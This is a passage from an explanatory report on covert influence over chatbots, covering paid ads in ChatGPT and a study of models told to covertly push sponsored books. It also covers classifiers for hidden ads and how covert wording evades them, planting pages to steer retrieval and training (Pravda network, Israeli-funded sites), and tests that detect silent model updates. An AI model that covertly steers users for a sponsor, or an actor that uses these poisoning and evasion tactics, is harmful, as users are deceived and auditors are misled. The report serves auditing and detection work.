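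This conclusion depends on how often the same brands would have appeared without the ads, a figure SE Ranking did not have. Advertising more than doubled their mentions if they would otherwise have appeared in 2 percent of answers, but did not help if they would have appeared in 5 percent. The ads can have added a mention to at most 4.44 percent of those answers, but the result does not show whether ChatGPT described the advertisers' rivals less favorably.

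### What other chatbot companies promise

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares companies' official policies as of May 2026. Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads. Microsoft shows ads in Copilot in a separate block and adds what it calls "ad voice", a short text connecting the ad to the conversation. This ties the ad a little more closely to the answer than OpenAI's format does, because Copilot itself introduces the ad.

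Google's policy on ads varies by product. It brought ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025. SE Ranking found ads on 29.45 percent of commercial queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune.

Users can easily see whether Claude displays ads, but not whether a company has secretly paid for a recommendation in its answers. An ad-free chatbot also has no visible list of advertisers for an auditor to compare with its answers. The main advantage of an ad-free policy is probably that a company without advertisers has less to gain from steering its users.

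### An experiment with a chatbot that sells

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well a model can steer shoppers when its operator tells it to. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States, who each chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so about 20 percent of participants would pick a sponsored book if they ignored all promotion.

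One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. In the placement condition, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion condition, it was also told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The last two conditions kept those instructions, but one added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, while the other told the model to hide what it was doing.

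| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, told to hide its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Under open persuasion, the average score was 17.9 percent, mostly because few participants noticed the promotion. Only 22.3 percent noticed any bias, but on average about 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

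Placing the sponsored book first in a chat made little difference compared with search, so the instruction to persuade accounts for nearly all of the effect. The models praised almost every sponsored book, often tying it to the reader's stated tastes. They also added warnings to the other books or described them flatly. These two tactics were most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book, though this doesn't prove cause, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. An auditor who only counts how often a chatbot names a brand would miss both tactics.

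The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that labels are ineffective, because the researchers had sized their groups to detect differences of about 10 points and could easily have missed a real reduction of 5. They also ran the labeled condition in February and the unlabeled one in January, with different participants. Still, the rate of sponsored choices with labels was 55.5 percent, far above the 20 percent expected by chance, which makes the labels a poor safeguard.

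People did not seem to regret their choices much. When the researchers offered everyone $1 in place of their book, between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, that share fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions.

The experiment shows that widely used models can do this when instructed, and that most users would not notice. User complaints are therefore a poor alarm for paid steering. It cannot show that any company gives its chatbot such instructions, because the researchers wrote them. The sizes of the effects may not carry over to real shops either. Participants were choosing a free book in a single session of about 11 minutes, and people who spend their own money on a laptop would probably look harder at the alternatives. On the other hand, the software promoted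 books at random, while a real advertiser would pick the customers most likely to buy. (Horta Ribeiro received an eBay research grant in November 2025, while the project was under way, but it did not pay for this work.)

Browsing records suggest that ordinary recommendations have much smaller effects. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked what people did online after an AI assistant mentioned a brand. Visits that suggested they were discovering the brand rose by 2.37 percentage points, but many of these people were already customers whose visits had begun to rise before the mention. After correcting for this, the increase was about 0.5 points, and only about 0.1 for retail activity. The difference shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can easily exaggerate an effect. Most of the mentions had no sales pitch, so the result doesn't contradict the experiment.

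### Finding ads in generated text

Software might be able to recognize unlabeled ads in a chatbot's answers by their language. Heineking and colleagues built several classifiers to do this, using a dataset of 44,727 answers from Brave Search, Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat. The dataset's creators had used language models to insert ads into 13,996 of the answers. The researchers trained the classifiers on 32,727 answers and held back 6,220 others for testing. Some classifiers judge whether one sentence follows naturally from the one before it. Others tag each word or part of a word as belonging to an ad or not.

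The researchers then acted as advertisers trying to escape detection. They had models rewrite the ads in four styles, pairing an overt or covert approach with an emotional or rational appeal, and repeated this with newer models. They measured recall, the share of ad-containing answers that a classifier detects.

MiniLM, a small sentence classifier, found 93.8 percent of the ads in the original style but only 62.7 percent of the covert, rational ones that newer models wrote. A simpler word-based classifier, which could run on a cheap phone, fell from 91.4 to 43.0 percent. The best tagging classifier, based on a model called ModernBERT, fell only from 99.8 to 98.8 percent at worst. Covert ads were harder to find because they use less of the glowing vocabulary that makes an ad recognizable.

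ModernBERT performed impressively on the test, but about 31 percent of the test answers contained ads, and ads might be much rarer in a real investigation. The classifier's precision of 99.5 percent implies about 10 false alarms among the 4,316 answers without ads, or 0.2 percent. If only 100 of every 100,000 answers contained a hidden ad, it would find nearly all of them but also flag about 220 answers without ads. An investigator could use it to choose which answers to read, but its flags alone would not justify accusing a company.

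The researchers also inserted every test ad into a finished answer, so they did not test answers written under the word-by-word auctions described above, where the bias may be spread through the whole text. Because a classifier detects promotional language rather than payment, it may flag enthusiastic praise for a product that nobody paid to promote and miss a paid recommendation written in neutral words.

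### A test of answer independence

To find out whether payment changes answers, an auditor has to compare answers with and without it. The auditor picks a brand that is about to start advertising and writes questions for which that brand would be a reasonable answer, such as requests for a good mattress under $800. The auditor then asks the same questions from accounts with ads and accounts without them, before and after the campaign begins. Each question goes into a new conversation with memory turned off, and whoever scores the answers should not know which account they came from. The auditor also records how often the chatbot recommends similar brands that do not advertise.

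Suppose recommendations of the brand rise from 20 to 26 percent on accounts with ads, and from 20 to 22 percent on accounts without them. The 2-point rise on accounts without ads probably has some other cause, such as a new model version or better reviews. Subtracting it from the 6-point rise on accounts with ads leaves 4 points that may be due to advertising. If the rivals' recommendations changed equally on both kinds of account, the estimate stays at 4.

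A paid plan may run a different model, so differences between Free and Plus answers may not be caused by ads. OpenAI lets Free users turn off ads, and comparing Free accounts with ads on and off is a better test, provided that the same model answers in both cases.

This comparison would miss a company that steered everyone's answers, such as by changing the model itself, because recommendations would rise on both kinds of account. The auditor would then have to rely on comparing the advertiser with its rivals. Those rivals should be about as well known as the advertiser, since popularity strongly influences which brands a chatbot mentions. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that when Gemini mentioned brands that were also named in its sources, about 40 percent of those mentions went to the most popular fifth of brands and 7 percent to the least popular fifth.

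Rivals are an imperfect control, however. If an answer has room for only three brands, promoting the advertiser pushes a rival out, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect. A brand that buys ads may also be improving its web pages to attract chatbots' recommendations, and any resulting increase would look like an effect of the ads. A cooperative advertiser could solve much of this by letting the auditor choose the ads' start date at random.

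The number of answers required is large but affordable. Auditors usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a change that is not there, and want an 80 percent chance of catching a real one. To detect a rise from 20 to 26 percent between two groups, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 770 independent answers.

The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second reflects the random variation in the answers, and the divisor reflects the size of the change. Smaller changes require many more answers to detect. A rise from 20 to 22 percent would take about 6,500 per group. The full design also has four groups instead of two (with and without ads, before and after), and random variation in all four adds up. Detecting an extra 6-point rise on the accounts with ads would take about 1,470 answers in each group, or roughly 5,900 in total. Measuring the rivals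 requires no additional questions because they appear in the same answers, though subtracting their change adds some noise.

That calculation requires independent answers, and an auditor cannot get 770 of them by asking one question 770 times. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), researchers put 16 prompts to ChatGPT ten times each. In its ten answers to one prompt, ChatGPT never named one organization but named a competitor nine times. Ten more repeats of that prompt would reveal very little about other questions. Using the same questions in every group removes part of the problem, but advertising might affect answers to some questions and not others, so several hundred different questions are better than a few with many repeats. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses simulations to work out how many repeats are enough for audits of brand recommendations.

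No published study appears to have run this test on a live service. SE Ranking collected answers once, after ads had started, and had no earlier answers for comparison. Lurie and colleagues studied who receives ads, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), written by three of them, describes the work the same way. Their audit involved more than 127,000 conversations. If they kept the answers, these could serve as the "before" measurements for brands that started advertising later.

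## Planting material that chatbots learn from and cite

Governments and businesses can try to influence chatbots' answers without contacting the companies that make them, by publishing web pages for the chatbots to learn from or retrieve. Israel has paid marketing firms to try this. But the best evidence that published text can shift a model's political answers concerns state news written mostly for human readers.

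### Training data and retrieval compared

Much training data comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds roughly 2 billion items a month. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched the archive for known propaganda operations, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Its English-language site had 37 pages in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

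Developers filter this material, so an archived page may never reach a model. The researchers tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, had learned by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could supply the rest. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological weapons research in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from "Reliable Russian News", part of another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The archive saved empty pages from a group of pro-China sites because their text loads through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

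Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so this test could not show whether newer models have learned from them.

Retrieval is faster and usually needs fewer pages. The speeds and costs below are rough estimates based on how the two routes work.

| | Training data | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, until a company trains and releases a new model | Hours to days, once the search tool has found the page |
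| Cost | Usually many pages or copies, which the developer may filter out | Sometimes a few pages that closely match the question |
| Persistence | As long as people use the model | Until the company blocks the site or the search tool prefers other pages |
| Traceability | The answer usually gives no sign of the source | The chatbot often cites the page |

According to DFRLab, a company can block a site from retrieval, but only full retraining can remove planted material from a model. This is a little too pessimistic, since a company can also use post-training or a filter to correct particular answers if it knows which ones need correcting.

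DFRLab also cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic and two British institutes that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model. That finding concerned a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, so it does not show that 250 articles can change what a chatbot generally tells people about a war.

### State-controlled news in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies. In the first, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for Chinese-language documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political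 leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

Companies do not publish their commercial models' training data, so the researchers tested whether those models had memorized state media. They took 20-word phrases typical of it and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

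A model can memorize a slogan without giving answers that reflect it, so the researchers measured the effect on answers by training copies of Llama 2 13b, a small open model, on additional Chinese documents. A copy trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Unscripted news from state-controlled media and random Chinese web pages shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese text, so the same number of articles would probably have a smaller effect on a commercial model.

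The researchers then compared commercial models' answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants pick the answer more favorable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time. When language models judged the answers instead, the figure ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

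These percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favorable, not by how much, and the difference can be modest. The Associated Press covered the research in a July 2026 story that also reported the Meta Oversight Board's English-language tests of refusals. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'"

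People who write in Chinese may be more favorable to China whatever the state does. To test whether press control matters more widely, the researchers examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. Where it was freest, there was little difference or a slight tendency the other way. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the comparison with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. This is a very strong correlation, but countries with a controlled press differ from others in many other ways that could contribute to it.

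Training data does not explain every case. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was more biased in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what its training data would predict. The model may have been deliberately tuned for foreign readers, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

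Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots, so the effect falls outside the definition of covert pressure, which requires an attempt. But it gives governments a reason to try, and they may gain influence even without publishing more. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced state media through 12 years of web archives. Among English-language pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the rise came after 2024, when many independent public broadcasters stopped letting web crawlers collect their pages.

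The 93 percent figure relies on 2025 classifications, which count the US government's international broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025. Smaller languages are more exposed, with state media supplying 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones.

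### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network looks much more like a deliberate attempt to reach chatbots. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 (American Sunlight Project, quoted by the AI Incident Database), yet it attracts few human readers. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Researchers call the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve it.

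In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate when they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok that April (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Of 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

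The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard built its audit around 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder. Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts of three kinds and asked each one 32 times:

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
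| Well-known false claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

NewsGuard's figure therefore applies when someone asks about a story the network has promoted. The lower figure comes from prompts that also cover well-known claims, for which chatbots have plenty of good sources. Neither set of prompts is a sample of what people normally ask, so neither figure measures how often users encounter Pravda's claims.

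The two groups also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. But their own study is small, with 416 answers to 13 questions, all collected on one day.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. Pravda may be the only site with a story about a particular laboratory in Armenia, so a chatbot that searches for it finds Pravda. They argue that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts. That test is too strict, because someone who wants chatbots to cite a false story has good reason to pick a subject that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.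 A co-author of NewsGuard's audit, writing in Lawfare, treats data voids and deliberate grooming as causes that can both be present.

The two sides partly answer different questions. A data void explains why a chatbot cited Pravda, while grooming describes what the network's owners were trying to do. The citations most likely came through retrieval, because Common Crawl held only 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024. The chatbots that both groups tested the following spring had probably learned little from it in training, though newer models may have learned more.

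Some developers now remove the Pravda network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model trained without the Pravda sites or other sites under European Union sanctions. Retrieval remains a problem. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that chatbots were still citing a sanctioned source.

### Israel's paid campaigns

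The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government to register and file their contracts. On September 18, 2025, Brad Parscale, who managed part of Trump's 2020 campaign, registered his firm Clock Tower X to work for Israel. Sludge (2025) reports that the contract, which ran through the advertising company Havas, was worth $6 million through the end of the year.

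Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* and other outlets quote the contract as promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract also promised at least 50 million ad impressions a month and said the firm would be evaluated on "sentiment movement" among the people it reached. Ad impressions do not measure chatbot answers, and public opinion can change for many other reasons.

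A later agreement, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June, lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, $31.5 million in total, all labeled "Digital Advertising". The accompanying form describes a US campaign against antisemitism and does not mention chatbots. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the whole contract at $46.5 million, but the firm also ran ads and a texting campaign, so this figure does not show how much Israel spent to influence chatbots.

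Clock Tower X set up at least 11 websites, including Allyvia, which promotes the US-Israeli alliance, and Paxpoint, which presents Israel as committed to peace. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the firm worked with Market Brew, a search modeling company it invests in. The team built a simulated AI platform to see which pages it would use, and found that well-sourced, tightly organized pages with a factual tone did best.

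A smaller campaign followed in August 2026. An ad agency called Piro, also working through Havas, created the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", whose website named no researchers. Within a week, the institute published more than 100 articles under titles such as "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" (Midlane, 2026, *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, Novara Media). The campaign cost $100,000, according to public filings.

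Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" but would not publish data. Piro also said its own tests had found ChatGPT and other chatbots using Hanover's articles. Journalists got mixed results:

| Campaign | Tester | Chatbots | Did they cite the campaign's sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | Axios | ChatGPT | No |
| Clock Tower X | Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | No |
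| Clock Tower X | Drop Site News | Perplexity, Copilot | Yes |
| Hanover Institute | Novara Media | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | No |
| Hanover Institute | Jerusalem Post | Perplexity | Yes |

The testers asked different questions at different times, so both Hanover results for Perplexity could be correct. The tests show that planted pages can get into answers, but not how often, because none of the testers reported how frequently a chatbot cited the sites over many repeats.

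A citation also doesn't prove that the page changed the answer. When Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. It might have given the same answer without Allyvia, because many US officials and think tanks hold that view. Drop Site says in its headline that the campaign is working. The campaign has succeeded in getting cited, but it hasn't been shown to change answers.

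Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his filings make the work transparent. Each site also carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". But chatbot users see the notice only if they open the page or the chatbot mentions it. Drop Site asked five chatbots about the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsorship, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. A page that discloses its sponsor to readers can therefore still put covert pressure on some chatbot users.

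### Commercial optimization

Businesses use similar methods to get chatbots to recommend their products, and agencies and software companies sell this as a service. Unlike with an ad, the chatbot company receives no money and may not know about it. The Hanover site ran on a commercial platform that promises to make chatbots cite its customers' content, according to AInauten's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel*, a summary of a Guardian investigation.

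Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that his company only makes information easier to retrieve. That fairly describes ordinary optimization, which may just help a chatbot find an accurate product page. But an obscure company can get its page into the sources and still not appear in the answer. In the study of Gemini's brand mentions described earlier, the most popular brands received far more of the mentions that matched a source than the least popular ones did.

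### A source check

To test whether planted pages changed an answer, an investigator can remove them and ask again. The investigator first saves the full answer and a copy of every page it cites, with the date, because the owner may later edit or delete the pages.

The investigator then groups pages that are not independent. FARA notices, company registers and website ownership records can reveal a common owner. Six cited sites with the same Clock Tower X notice count as one source. Ownership records miss copied text, so the investigator also compares the wording, as Waight and colleagues did by looking for shared five-word sequences. Comparing wording matters for the Pravda network because a chatbot that loses access to a Pravda page may find the same article on the site that Pravda copied.

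Next, the investigator reruns the question without the suspect group. Some companies' APIs can exclude specific websites from a search. Otherwise, the investigator can turn search off and give the model the saved pages directly, once with the suspect group and once without. Neither method exactly reproduces the consumer app, which may use different instructions or search settings.

Removing any pages can change an answer, so the test also needs a comparison in which the investigator removes the same number of unrelated pages. Suppose the chatbot supports closer military cooperation in 60 percent of 200 answers when it has every page. The share is 58 percent without the unrelated pages and 44 percent without the Clock Tower X pages. The best estimate of the campaign's effect on this question is 14 points, the difference between 58 and 44. With 200 answers in each group, the margin of error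 is about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Li and colleagues gave models state media articles about territorial disputes, and the models' answers shifted toward the claims of the country that had published the articles. The shift was largest with English-language articles, which governments often write for foreign readers.

If removing the suspect pages does not change the answer, other pages may support it, or the model may have learned it in training. Rerunning the question with no sources helps to separate these explanations. If the answer stays the same, it does not depend on retrieval, and the investigator has to examine the model itself.

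## Detecting that a deployed model has changed

An investigator who suspects that someone has altered a chatbot first has to establish from its answers that it changed, because the model's name doesn't reliably show this. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine label versions with dates or numbers, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm which version is answering. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Seven of the nine companies also run a consumer chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated version it uses.

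### Why an unchanged model gives varying answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and the full set of these probabilities is called a distribution. Responses collected in March are a sample from the March distribution, P, and responses collected in April are a sample from the April distribution, Q. A two-sample test assumes that P and Q are the same and calculates how often chance alone would produce samples that differ at least as much as these do. That frequency is the p-value. If the p-value is 0.01, an unchanged model would show a difference this large in 1 percent of tests. This does not mean that there is a 1 percent chance that the model is unchanged, and the p-value does not show in which direction the answers moved.

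Samples from an unchanged model differ partly because companies add randomness on purpose. The model computes a score, z, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It then turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, T:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance at temperature 1 and an 88 percent chance at 0.5. At temperature 0, the model picks the token with the highest score.

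Answers can vary even at temperature 0, because the model's scores for the next token vary slightly between identical requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how its calculations round. Identical requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around steady averages.

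### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues used those averages to build a very cheap test. Some companies' APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a model) return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the 5 to 20 likeliest next tokens. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.5 corresponds to 61 percent and −1.2 to 30 percent. Logprobs contain far more information than the one token that the model finally picks. The test has four steps:

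1. Send the same short prompt N times in each period, asking for one token of output and the logprobs. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
2. Average each token's logprob within each period. If Lⱼᵢ is the logprob of token i in response j, its average is āᵢ = (1 ÷ N) × Σⱼ Lⱼᵢ.
3. Take the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages across all n tokens: S = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(first period) − āᵢ(second period)|.
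4. Pool the 2N responses, shuffle them into two groups of N, and compute S again. Repeat this B times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one: p = (number of shuffles with S(shuffled) ≥ S) ÷ B.

If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which period a response came from, so the real S should look like a typical shuffled one. Here is an invented example with two tokens and four responses a week:

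| Token | Logprobs in week 1 | Average | Logprobs in week 2 | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.62, −0.58, −0.60, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "I" | −1.20, −1.24, −1.18, −1.18 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.04, −0.98, −0.98 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.15. Eight responses can form two groups of four in 70 ways. Only the real grouping and the same grouping with the week labels reversed give an S of 0.15. Swapping one response from each week roughly halves S. The p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03. Larger samples have too many groupings to list, so the program tries a random selection of them.

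To find out how small a change the test can detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They trained some further on 1 to 512 examples. In others, they deleted some of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or added random noise to them. They compared logprob tracking with two existing approaches. One, model equality testing, compares samples of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. The other compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

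| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy may be luck, but the difference in their cost is not. Logprob tracking was also much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions were reliable only when one in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were.

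The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting a new sample of ten responses takes ten hours. The benchmark also left out altered system prompts and filters, which matter for covert pressure. Its largest model had 8 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one company's API. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change, and one of the 14 xAI endpoints did. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though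 Nebius said it makes changes regularly. No company confirmed any particular change, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were false alarms.

### Border inputs

Most services do not return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such services, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking, that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same score. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the token with the higher score, but when the scores are this close, small rounding differences decide the choice, so the model might answer "The" to one request and "A" to the next.

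Finding such prompts takes only trial and error. The researchers sent thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept as border inputs those whose first output token varied. After 1,000 prompts, they had found at least one border input for 73 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. The search must be repeated for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work on another.

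Border inputs are sensitive because even a tiny change breaks the tie. Suppose a change to the model moves the gap between two tokens' scores by a small amount, δ, and p is the probability of the leading token. For two tokens, the researchers' signal-to-noise formula reduces to

signal² ÷ noise² = p × (1 − p) × δ² ÷ T² for each response.

At a tie, p is 0.5 and p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at any temperature, so dividing by T² makes the signal grow without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, p approaches 1 at low temperatures, and p × (1 − p) shrinks much faster than T². At a temperature of 0.1, a tied prompt is about 5,500 times as informative per response as one whose leading token is ahead by one point. An auditor who sent the untied prompt would almost always get the same token before and after the change.

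To monitor an endpoint, the researchers stored 50 responses to each of five border inputs, then collected three new responses to each at every check. If the model has changed, each input tends to produce the same token every time. Three responses to a single input are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged input with two evenly matched tokens gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. But if the inputs behave independently, all five would do so in only about one in a thousand checks.

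On an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, this approach reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price. The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has a public explanation. The hosting company Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

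The method's theory describes what happens as the temperature approaches 0, but many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0. Chauvin calls this a mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* and suspects that some providers have hard-coded special behavior for that setting. The test fails when a company hides the model's reasoning, because the first token the model generates is then invisible. This happened on two endpoints.

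### Tests of whole answers

A change in the first token after "x" does not show that any user received a different answer. Tests of longer or more meaningful answers come closer to what users see, but they need more data or better access:

| Test | What the auditor needs | Responses in one test |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 20 single tokens in the benchmark |
| Border-input tracking | Text, plus stored responses | 15 single tokens |
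| Behavioral shift test | Text, a way to score it, and answers from the original model | Usually hundreds of answers |
| Distributional fingerprint audit | Text, plus a trusted reference | 250 short choices |
| API-TAIL | Text, plus the model's weights | 200 answers |

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for changes in a particular behavior, such as toxicity. The auditor scores every answer from 0 to 1 for that behavior and compares the old model's scores with the new one's. The test tracks the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on each new batch of answers that the two models' scores will differ in a way that a small neural network has learned from earlier batches. If the models behave identically, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever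 reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every batch and declare a change once it reaches $20. If each batch multiplies the money by 1.2, that takes 17 batches.

The researchers tried the test on three open models whose safety training they had undone to varying degrees. For Llama 3, it detected almost 80 percent of even the most subtly altered versions within 2,000 answers, and it flagged unchanged models less than 5 percent of the time. An auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores differences no larger than those caused by, for example, a new temperature setting, which is useful when small changes are common and harmless. The researchers warn that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, and it depends on a reliable way to score the behavior.

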